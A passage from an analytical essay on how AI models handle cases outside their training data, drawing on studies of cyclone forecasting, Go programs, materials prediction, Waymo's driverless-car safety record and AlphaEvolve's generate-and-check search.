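Most of the other ten tasks probably defeated the models because they were hard to learn, not because training left out longer inputs. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one type of transformer on examples of every length up to 256, and it still failed to master eight of the ten tasks at full length. On one of them, deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, it could not even fit its training examples. Only two tasks, both versions of matching brackets with limited nesting, were learnable at full length but did not extend from shorter inputs.

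No single method of representing position worked on every task. For one kind of bracket matching, the researchers trained 27 types of network five times each, and only one of the 135 runs succeeded. They could identify it because they had the correct answers for long inputs. An engineer who trained 135 models on small pumps would need test results from large pumps to find out which model extrapolated.

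Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five commercial LLMs, with instructions in ordinary language and three solved examples. When the LLMs had to answer without writing out any working, they reliably solved only two kinds of task at length 128. They could check whether every item in a list was a 1, and whether a list of connections contained a particular one. They failed to count 1s and 0s, which much smaller networks had learned. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that length, though it still failed at binary addition and at one task that required looking up three items. (It also failed at matching brackets, but the researchers think the required answer format was probably to blame.)

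This part of the study shows that an LLM can fail at a task in one pass and solve it by working through the steps, so a failure without reasoning is poor evidence that a case is beyond the model. It can't establish whether GPT-5 extrapolated, because GPT-5's training data are not public.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather forecasting is a closer test for engineering than puzzles are, because the strongest storms are the tail of a real physical distribution and follow the same laws as weak ones. A model that had learned those laws from weak storms should be able to forecast strong ones.

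*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens. Gray swans are events that are physically possible but so rare that the record contains none. The study used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, and repeats this step to forecast further. It learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2015.

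The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure, since stronger storms have lower pressure. They trained one version of FourCastNet on all the data. For a second version, they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five categories. It also removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison they trained a third version on data with a random quarter removed but strong storms still included. For two more versions, they removed strong storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the Western Pacific.

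They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested the resulting 25 models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023, all of about Category 5 with pressures below 970 hectopascals. The version trained on all the data and the one trained on the random three quarters forecast these storms fairly well, though both tended to underestimate their strength.

The version trained without strong storms failed to predict how strong they would become. If a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hectopascals, the model predicted some strengthening, which slowed sharply near 988. The predicted pressure barely fell below 980. If the forecast began a day after the storm passed 988, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. None of its forecasts reached the lowest pressures that occurred. A few fell to 970, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

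Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, shows what such an error could mean in practice. Nearly all the forecasts from the two versions trained on strong storms reached Category 5, but about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had the hurricane weakening at first and never exceeding about Category 3, with no indication that anything was wrong.

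This version was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, and it predicted the paths of the strong storms about as well. An average score would therefore not have revealed the problem. The equivalent for a valve would be a learned model that is accurate for every surge up to 130 bar but predicts about 130 bar for a surge that reaches 160.

### Strong storms from somewhere else

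The training data for this version of FourCastNet still contained many storms with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but only from outside the tropics. Sun and colleagues think these storms did not help because they work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone is driven by heat released as water vapor condenses, and its winds are strongest near the low-pressure center. Storms at higher latitudes draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, and low pressure at those latitudes often occurs without strong winds.

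The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better. They predicted that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, and for many storms the predicted pressure fell well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without that ocean's strong storms performed about as well as the one trained on everything. The researchers found this surprising because the model's inputs implicitly identify the region, so it could have learned separate rules for each ocean. They attribute the success to tropical cyclones having similar physics in both oceans.

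A later study, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, uses "translocation" to mean applying what a model has learned in one region to an event unprecedented in another. Its example is Dubai's record rainfall in 2024. An engineering equivalent would be using records of pressure surges in chemical plants to predict how a rocket valve behaves under a similar surge. The cyclone results suggest that this can work if the same physics determines both outcomes, but may fail if only one measurement is similar.

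The cyclone study tested only one model, FourCastNet, because training many versions is expensive, so its result may not hold for other models. According to the study, other AI weather models should behave similarly because they learn in similar ways, but it did not test this. In a real cyclone, the winds above the lowest layer of air balance the force from the pressure difference. FourCastNet's forecasts also broke this balance within about 200 kilometers of the center, even when the model had trained on all the data, including strong storms. A model that had learned this balance properly might extrapolate better.

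### Record-breaking weather and newer forecasts

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares the main European physics-based forecast with AI models including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on weather that broke records. Physics-based models calculate the motion of the air from equations that also apply to storms nobody has seen. AI models of this kind are often more accurate on ordinary weather, but the physics-based forecast had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecasting range. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

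This is direct evidence of a weakness in the tail, but part of the weakness may have another cause. Each of these AI models produces a single forecast and learns mainly by reducing its average error. When the outcome is uncertain, such a model tends to predict something near the middle of the possibilities, which makes extremes look too mild even if the training data contain similar ones. FourCastNet had this bias even when its training data included all the strong storms. The researchers also selected days when a record fell, and that selection makes even a well-made cautious forecast look too cautious on average.

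Newer models avoid some of this by generating many possible forecasts and learning to match the range of outcomes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on tropical cyclones. For about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025, a model called FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the leading European physics-based system did. GenCast did so for 78 percent. Both AI models improved on the physics-based system by a larger percentage near cyclones than worldwide, the opposite of what a simple version of premise 2 would predict.

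The researchers started with 53 cyclones and dropped any that at least one system detected in too few of its forecasts. This probably doesn't explain the AI models' lead, since FGN detected the storms in 79 percent of its forecasts, compared with 66 percent for the physics-based system. A stronger qualification is that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. Peak wind speed is the rare part, and both AI models still underestimated it, while the physics-based system was closer to the reference data.

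Unlike Sun and his co-authors, Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove strong storms from the training data. These models had learned from decades of weather that included many strong cyclones, although cyclones cover only about 0.5 percent of the points in a global simulation. Their results are evidence that a model can learn a great deal about rare events in its training data, but they provide much less evidence about events stronger than any in that data.

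Better data can also reduce the error in peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. The paper reports that the model predicts intensity better than HAFS, a specialized physics-based model with a far finer grid. This counts against the data half of premise 3 where the missing examples exist and somebody can collect them, but not for storms that nobody has recorded.

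### Training on more unusual tasks

Developers can also choose training data with a heavier tail, so that the model sees more unusual cases. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) studied how this choice affects a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without changing its parameters. Engineers use this ability when they give an LLM three test results and ask it to predict the fourth.

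In their theory, a set of numbers describes each task, such as the average level to which a fluctuating quantity returns and how fast it returns. Suppose a single number describes each task, and its values in the training data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Only about 2 tasks in a billion will differ from the average by more than 6. If the values instead follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail, about 1 task in 110 will differ by that much. A million training tasks would then include about 9,000 of these extreme tasks, while a million drawn from the bell curve would almost certainly include none.

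Azizian and Hasan conclude that heavier tails make a model better at identifying the right task from the examples, especially when the new tasks differ from those in training. But the model also needs more training tasks to perform as well on new tasks as on old ones. They report that experiments on simulated random processes are consistent with this.

Part of the reason for the drawback is visible in their theorem. Its first guarantee limits the gap between old and new tasks to an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training tasks. Quadrupling the tasks therefore halves the limit. But to use this guarantee with a probability δ of being wrong, one needs

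δ ≥ Ne^(−q),

where q is the highest whole-number power of the task's size that has a finite average. With 1,000 tasks and δ = 1 percent, q must be at least 12. A bell curve satisfies this because all its powers have finite averages, but for the t-distribution in the example q is only 2.

So a developer who expects unfamiliar requests should include unusual tasks in training, and will need many tasks for this to help. That is feasible for simulated processes, which a computer can generate without limit, but much harder for rocket valves, where each unusual example may require building and testing hardware. The theorem gives an upper bound, so it does not prove that training on a small heavy-tailed set must give poor results.

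According to the University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?*, the researchers who ran the FourCastNet study want to improve forecasts of extremes more efficiently by working out where additional training data would help most. They think the AI weather models themselves can help identify where that is.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

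A system can be far better than any person on average and still fail badly in rare situations. The best-known example is KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play at a superhuman level.

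The attacker was not good at Go in general. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which the attacker then surrounded. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. The strategy also worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had not trained against, and expert human players could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

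This weakness has been hard to repair, even though a computer can generate any number of games in which somebody tries the trick. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: training on positions that people had constructed to include the trick, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these protected the program against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new variations on surrounding a ring.

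This supports both premise 2 and the data half of premise 3. The rules were the same and only the arrangement of stones was unusual, yet large amounts of extra training did not remove the weakness. But Go has about 10^170 legal positions, so most games soon reach one that has never occurred before. KataGo plays these new positions better than any person does, so novelty alone is not enough to make it fail.

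Rare positions caused a high rate of failure only because an opponent searched for them. No opponent searches for the weak points of a rocket valve, so such failures could be very rare in use. But an engineer who uses a learned model to compare a million designs is running a similar search. The designs with the highest predicted scores will include those the model overrates most, unless a separate test catches them.

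### Tests that look out of distribution

Leaving something out of training does not guarantee a difficult test. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. Researchers in this field often remove from the training data every material that contains a particular chemical element or has a particular crystal symmetry, then test how well the model predicts the properties of the missing materials. The study covered more than 700 such tests.

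The models, including fairly simple ones that combine many decision trees, did well on most of the tests. The researchers then examined how the materials were distributed in the models' descriptions of them. In most of the tests, the materials left out of training were in regions that other materials covered well. For example, an alloy containing an unfamiliar metal might closely resemble alloys of neighboring metals. Where the models did badly, the missing materials were mostly outside those regions.

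In those difficult cases, more training data or longer training helped little and sometimes made the predictions worse. This is some of the strongest evidence for the data half of premise 3, because it concerns real physical properties that engineers use. The easy tests can therefore make both the models and the benefits of more data look better than they are.

In most of these tests, the models' predictions about the missing element were right, which is what matters to a materials engineer who needs to know about that element. Critics of AI could still take the easy cases as confirmation that the models only interpolate. The results also show that being new to the model is a poor predictor of failure, because a model can predict well for an element missing from its training data if the remaining data contain materials that behave similarly.

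### Which kinds of change cause failure

Of the four senses of "out of distribution", a change in how often a familiar kind of case occurs caused the least trouble in these studies. The weather models were trained on few strong cyclones compared with ordinary weather, and they still forecast these cyclones usefully, though they tended to underestimate their strength.

Models failed most clearly on values beyond the range of their training data, especially when FourCastNet was trained without any strong tropical cyclones. However, some transformers handled inputs eight times longer than those in training, because the same simple procedure worked at every length.

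Models had mixed results on new combinations. They succeeded with many elements missing from their training data and partly succeeded with strong storms in a different ocean, but failed at a new sequence of two letter operations. The successes occurred where the training data were varied and the same rule applied to the new case. The Go programs show that isolated failures can persist even in a system that handles nearly all new combinations very well.

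None of the experiments directly tested a change in mechanism, such as the supplier's change to the rubber. Such a change would also mislead an engineer who had the same records.

Premise 2 is therefore true of some new cases and false of many others. In several of the failures, the model produced something close to its training data. The letter models repeated a familiar sequence, and FourCastNet forecast strong storms as weaker than they were, closer to the storms it was trained on. This pattern fits Howard's complaint about the designs he gets from LLMs.

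## Self-driving cars as a test of collecting more data

The data half of premise 3 is the claim that collecting more examples will not close the gap. Makers of self-driving cars have spent many years and tens of billions of dollars on work that tests this claim for driving. Their early plan was to keep driving, see what the cars handled badly, and fix each problem until hardly any were left.

### Koopman's two fleets

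Philip Koopman explained why this plan might fail in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop. Koopman is the Carnegie Mellon engineer whom Marcus quoted on the overturned trailer. He started from a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles. Showing that a car meets this target takes three to ten times that distance, or up to a billion miles. By his estimate, a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He then asked what the developers would have gained from driving that far.

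Suppose two fleets each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each kind occurs about ten times. The chance that any kind never appears is below 1 percent, so the developers may be able to fix them all.

The second fleet faces 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The test again produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, so the developers see only about 1 percent of the kinds. After they fix those, the fleet encounters a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million. They would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises.

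A developer can use the log of surprises to work out which of the two fleets he has, because the missing mass after a billion miles is close to zero for the first fleet and about 99 percent for the second. The safety record before the test doesn't help, because it is the same for both.

Koopman's calculation favors the developers by assuming that every fix works, but it also makes the unfavorable assumption that each fix helps with only one kind of surprise. In a blog post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he acknowledged that developers can generalize from what they see on the road to whole classes of unusual situations, and that this will help. He thought a heavy tail could still defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. But nobody had counted the kinds of surprise, and he put a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide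 following the calculation.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from even when they are in the data. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) explains why mathematically.

During training, a program uses a batch of examples to estimate how it should adjust each parameter. The estimate varies from batch to batch. Liu and Feng suppose that only a small share ρ of driving, such as crashes and near misses, has anything to teach a model about safety. The adjustments from all the other examples average out to zero, but individually they are not zero, so they add noise. If ordinary and critical examples also produce adjustments of similar size, then

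variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the critical ones.

When one example in a million is critical, including the ordinary examples makes the variance of an estimate at least a million times larger than using the critical ones alone. A developer who includes them therefore needs at least a million times as much data to get an equally precise estimate.

Liu and Feng note that the assumption about similar size is most plausible early in training. Once a model handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples require only small adjustments and add much less noise. If they required no adjustment, the penalty would disappear.

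The theorem also points to a remedy, training only on the critical examples, but somebody has to identify them first. Crashes alone are not enough, because the model also needs near misses to learn what determines whether a crash happens. A recording of a crash may also be mostly uneventful driving, with only a few seconds worth learning from.

### Generating rare scenes

Developers can produce rare events in a simulator instead of waiting for them on the road. Suppose a child runs out from behind a truck once in a million trips. A simulator can make this happen in one trip out of 100, so the model gets 10,000 times as much practice with it. To estimate the real crash rate from these trips, the developer counts each such crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. Liu and Feng warn that this correction can become extremely imprecise when a scene has many variables, so most such tests had used simple scenes.

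Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that Nvidia sells tools for producing varied driving scenes and promotes them as a way to get training data as diverse as the real world. Koopman objected in 2018 that a simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. Generated scenes can add examples of known kinds of cases to the training data, which is the easiest sort of gap to close, and they can combine familiar things in new ways. They are much less likely to contain a hazard that neither the developers nor their data suggest.

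The simulated traffic also has to behave realistically. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded accelerations of human-driven and self-driving vehicles with a model's predictions. Simulators often assume that the differences between the two follow a bell curve. Across the datasets, differences of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as a bell curve implies, so a simulator that assumed one would produce far too few emergencies. A power law overestimated the frequency of these large differences only slightly, and simulations that used it produced realistic crash rates.

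For Waymo's vehicles, the fitted curve corresponds to an α of about 4.3, so a large deviation is about 20 times rarer than one half its size. This tail is much lighter than those of project costs or nuclear accidents, but it describes only the size of deviations. Hard braking could have a hundred different causes or a hundred thousand, so this result doesn't show which of Koopman's fleets is closer to reality.

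### Waymo's crash rates

The best evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, which has carried the public in cars without a driver since 2020. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, about a quarter of Koopman's billion miles. Waymo publishes its crash rates in five urban areas alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
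|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The figures in the last row imply only three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, but even the low end would be a large improvement.

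Deaths alone are too rare for a comparison, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) points out. Liu and Feng put the human rate at about one fatal event per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 2.7 fatal events over Waymo's 271 million miles, and a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 7 percent chance of having none.

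Waymo calculates the crash rates for human drivers from police reports and traffic counts. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32 percent of them go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow.

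An independent study reached a similar result with older data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* in July 2026. From the crash reports that companies filed between 2021 and 2024, its researchers kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. It had 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

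The results varied by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because the law doesn't require them to publish their mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

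### What the averages leave open

Some critics object to the comparison with the average driver, who may be distracted or driving an old car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that the numbers mainly measure how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that researchers normally compare a new safety technology with existing traffic first. It also says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

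The critics' point matters for the argument about heavy tails because a car could have a low overall crash rate and still be worse than people in unfamiliar situations. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, 3.8 in familiar situations and 0.2 in unfamiliar ones. A self-driving car that never gets drunk or looks at a phone might have 0.5 in familiar situations and 0.8 in unfamiliar ones. It would crash about two-thirds less often overall but four times as often in unfamiliar situations. The published figures can't rule this out because nobody sorts crashes by how familiar the situation was.

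Waymo's crash figures do show improvement over time. An earlier count was 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or one every 2.1 million. The latest figures imply 80 in 271.3 million miles, so the additional 200 million miles had 46, or one every 4.4 million. Koopman's second fleet would have improved by well under 1 percent over this distance. Some of Waymo's improvement may come from new hardware, different cities or changes in what it counts. But a fall this large in the crash rate suggests that many serious crashes have causes that recur often enough for engineers to find and fix, as in Koopman's first fleet. Surprises that rarely lead to a crash could still be like those in the second fleet.

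### When retraining did not work

School buses are common, yet Waymo struggled to teach its cars to stop for them. In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. One car in Austin stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall for more than 3,000 vehicles and said it had already updated all of them in November.

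According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, began reviewing that fix in November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo says it has made major improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If so, the fix eventually worked, though that period includes the summer holidays.

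Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a Wired report that a school district tried to help train the cars to stop for buses, without success. He does not claim to know why, but he suspects end-to-end learning, in which one system learns the whole task from sensor readings to steering and braking. Such a system can learn sophisticated behavior with less engineering, but when it learns a bad habit, it may be hard to find the examples that will remove it. KataGo's blind spot was similarly hard to train away.

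Buses are therefore good evidence for the data half of premise 3 but poor evidence for a heavy tail. Koopman would still call them an edge case, because he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. He also counts any mistake not caused by faulty equipment as an edge case by definition, which has the same weakness as blaming the training distribution after every failure.

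### Closed lanes, hand signals and a power cut

Other failures fit the idea of a heavy tail better, since they involved familiar things in unusual arrangements. Koopman's example is a person holding a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding up the pole, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign around. A model can be trained on plenty of examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning the difference.

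Waymo's cars had trouble with several situations of this sort in 2026. Some drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones, so Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). California barred the cars from its freeways in November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports two further recalls that month. One was for a problem with closed freeway lanes that Waymo had not finished fixing. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

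In San Antonio, an empty Waymo car detected that the water on a flooded road might be too deep, slowed down, and drove in anyway. Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it worked on a fix, according to the news aggregator Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). Like the freeway decision, this limits where the cars drive instead of improving how they handle the hazard, just as engineers state operating limits for a valve.

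The published crash rates reflect few of these problems. They cover only surface streets, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed freeway lanes.

The rates also don't measure failures that affect many cars at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and hundreds of Waymo cars stalled. Head Topics reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, and that the stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Koopman told Yoshida that computer drivers all react the same way to such an event, unlike human drivers, who each react differently. Even if 98 percent of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 block streets during an emergency.

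The two-fleet calculation treats surprises as separate events. Like the tsunami at Fukushima, a power cut is a single event that causes many failures, so counting surprises per mile understates the harm it can do.

### People behind the driverless cars

When one of these cars is unsure what to do, it can request help from a person at a remote center. Koopman considers these remote assistants essential to safety and thinks robotaxis are viable without them only under tight restrictions. He argues that by relying on them, the industry has already admitted that it can't handle the heavy tail of rare situations through training alone.

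For this arrangement to work, the car has to detect that it needs help. Learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, as FourCastNet was when it forecast that a strengthening hurricane would weaken. The assistant then has to understand the scene, perhaps including a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier. Doing so can take tens of seconds or longer, and the assistant may not be allowed to move the car. Assistants also make mistakes that the car can't correct. In January 2026, Head Topics reports, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because an assistant had wrongly confirmed that no children were present. During a power cut, hundreds of cars may request help at once.

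Waymo's crash rates therefore describe a system that includes people, and they don't show what the software could do alone. But remote assistants probably don't explain most of the reduction in crashes. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had about 404. Intersection crashes usually develop within seconds, too fast for a remote assistant to step in. The assistants matter more when a car has stopped safely and can't work out how to continue.

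### Two readings of the record

Koopman wrote in 2026 that the heavy-tail training problem will probably not be solved in the foreseeable future. The world keeps changing, and the distribution of rare events may be too heavy-tailed for anyone to collect enough of them. People also meet situations they have never seen, but he thinks they usually cope because they understand better how the world works, and they often notice that something feels wrong and slow down while they figure it out.

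On the opposing reading, self-driving cars did not have to handle every rare situation well to become safer than human drivers. Liu and Feng estimated in 2022 that they were more than ten times less safe, using a rough measure that compared human crashes with how often a car gave up control during testing. Waymo's cars now crash much less often than human drivers on the streets it serves, even though they still meet situations they handle badly. Waymo achieved this by making its cars very good in common situations, fixing recurring causes of failure, avoiding some roads and having the cars ask people for help.

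The evidence supports both readings. Collecting more data has not closed the gap, so the data half of premise 3 looks right for driving so far. But despite the gap, the whole system's crash rate was no higher than human drivers'. Koopman says that nobody needs to catch every edge case, only enough of them for the remaining risk to be acceptable. He thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from that, if they can reach it at all. His standard is stricter than beating the average driver, and which of the two applies to engineering is a separate question.

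### From driving to design

A self-driving car has much less time to respond to a surprise than an engineer does. In January 2026, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica climbed out of a car in a line of stopped traffic, and a Waymo car that had been traveling at about 17 miles per hour hit her, causing minor injuries. At that speed a car covers nearly 8 metres every second, so no remote assistant could have helped in time, and the car could not run an experiment. An AI system designing the rocket valve can safely wait a week for the results of a seal test. The difficulty of reacting to surprises on the road is therefore weak evidence that AI faces a similar limit in engineering design.

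But novel engineering is harder than driving in other ways, including how little data it produces. Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles of experience in three months, while a team with a new propellant may have only a few dozen test firings. If hundreds of millions of miles have not closed the gap in driving, passively collecting data is even less likely to close it for the valve.

Waymo can also make up for poor results in rare situations with excellent results in ordinary ones, because nearly all its miles are ordinary driving. This is much harder in a novel engineering project, because excellent routine parts can't make up for a seal that dissolves. An AI designer also can't avoid the unfamiliar propellant the way Waymo avoids flooded roads, because the valve's purpose is to handle that propellant.

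A flaw in the design would be present in every valve, just as a flaw in Waymo's software is present in every car, but the engineers can test one valve before they build the rest.

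## Reasoning, search, simulation and experiment as ways past the training data

Checking a design is often much easier than producing one, so a system whose designs are nearly always wrong might still deliver a valve that works, by checking each design and rejecting the failures. This is a reason to doubt the second half of premise 3, that nothing an AI system does during a task, such as reasoning, searching, simulating or experimenting, closes the gap left by its training data.

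### Generate and check

Suppose a model's valve designs are right once in 1,000 proposals, and each proposal is an independent attempt. The chance that 1,000 proposals include at least one right design is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

With 3,000 proposals, the chance that at least one is right is about 95 percent, and a computer can generate that many overnight. A checker then has to find the right design among them. A checker is anything that can distinguish a good design from a bad one, such as a proof, a test suite, a simulator or a physical test.

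Suppose the checker passes every right design and 1 percent of the wrong ones. From 1,000 proposals it will pass, on average, one right design and about ten wrong ones, so only about 9 percent of the accepted designs are right. If it passes only 0.01 percent of the wrong ones, about 91 percent are right. In general, if a share p of the proposals are right and the checker passes a share f of the wrong ones, then

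share of accepted designs that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Right proposals | Accepted designs that are right, if the checker passes 1% of wrong ones | If it passes 0.01% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

Reasoning before answering raises p, which makes any given checker more useful. An unfamiliar task lowers p. It also tends to raise f, because the simulator's builders had no data on the unfamiliar conditions either.

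A weak check can greatly reduce the number of designs that need a strong one. A simulator that passes 1 percent of the wrong valves reduces 1,000 designs to about 11, which engineers can build and test. If the physical test also passes 1 percent of wrong designs, and its errors are unrelated to the simulator's, only 0.01 percent of wrong designs pass both. But if the simulator and the test both use pure propellant, and the real supply contains an impurity, the second check may add almost nothing.

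### When more attempts do not help

The 63 percent figure assumes the model has the same small chance on every problem. Suppose instead it has a 1 in 100 chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the others. Its average success rate is still 1 in 1,000, but 1,000 attempts at each problem would solve only about 10 percent of them, and a million attempts would solve no more. If Howard is right that an LLM asked for something new designs something superficially similar, all 1,000 proposals might be methane valves with the wrong seals.

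Search can sometimes reach a design that the model would almost never propose in one attempt. Suppose the valve needs three unusual choices, and the model makes each of them once in 1,000 proposals. It will make all three together once in a billion proposals. But if the checker gives a higher score for each right choice, the system can keep whichever one turns up first and build on it, so it needs only about 1,800 proposals on average. This depends on partial successes scoring better than failures. If the test shows only whether the valve worked, the system can't tell which partial designs to keep.

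An extensive search also finds the checker's mistakes, much as the program trained to beat KataGo found KataGo's blind spot. Suppose 1,000 valves are equally good, and a simulator's estimates of their performance vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 5 percent. On average, the valve with the highest score will look about 16 percent better than it is, or 24 percent better if there are a million valves. Real simulators can overestimate the top valve by much more, because their errors may be enormous for a few strange designs.

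### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines an LLM with a search of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it in detail. The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

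1. It picks an earlier version of the program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt, with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or papers.
3. An LLM proposes a change, usually by quoting the lines to replace and writing new ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the change and runs the evaluation function, starting with easy tests and dropping versions that do badly.
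5. It stores the new version and its scores in the database.

The database keeps varied versions as well as the best ones, so the search doesn't settle too early on a single idea. The LLM's parameters stay fixed throughout, so anything AlphaEvolve learns about the problem is stored in the database and reaches the LLM through the prompt.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. Multiplying two 4×4 grids of numbers the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a standard search program, and the resulting program found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but nobody could apply them repeatedly to multiply larger grids. The evaluation rounded the numbers in each candidate method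 to whole or half numbers so that it could check the method exactly.

This counts against the strictest reading of premise 3. Nobody had found such a method in 56 years, so the LLM could not have copied it from the training data. The LLM supplied mostly standard techniques, such as adding random noise to escape dead ends, and the search found a way to combine them into a program that worked.

### AlphaEvolve in engineering

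Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computer systems, and most figures for the results come from the company. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a rule the system found for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also sped up an important calculation in training the Gemini models by 23 percent, which shortened total training time by 1 percent, and made one version of a standard LLM component up to 32.5 percent faster. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and engineers verified that the circuit still computed the same function.

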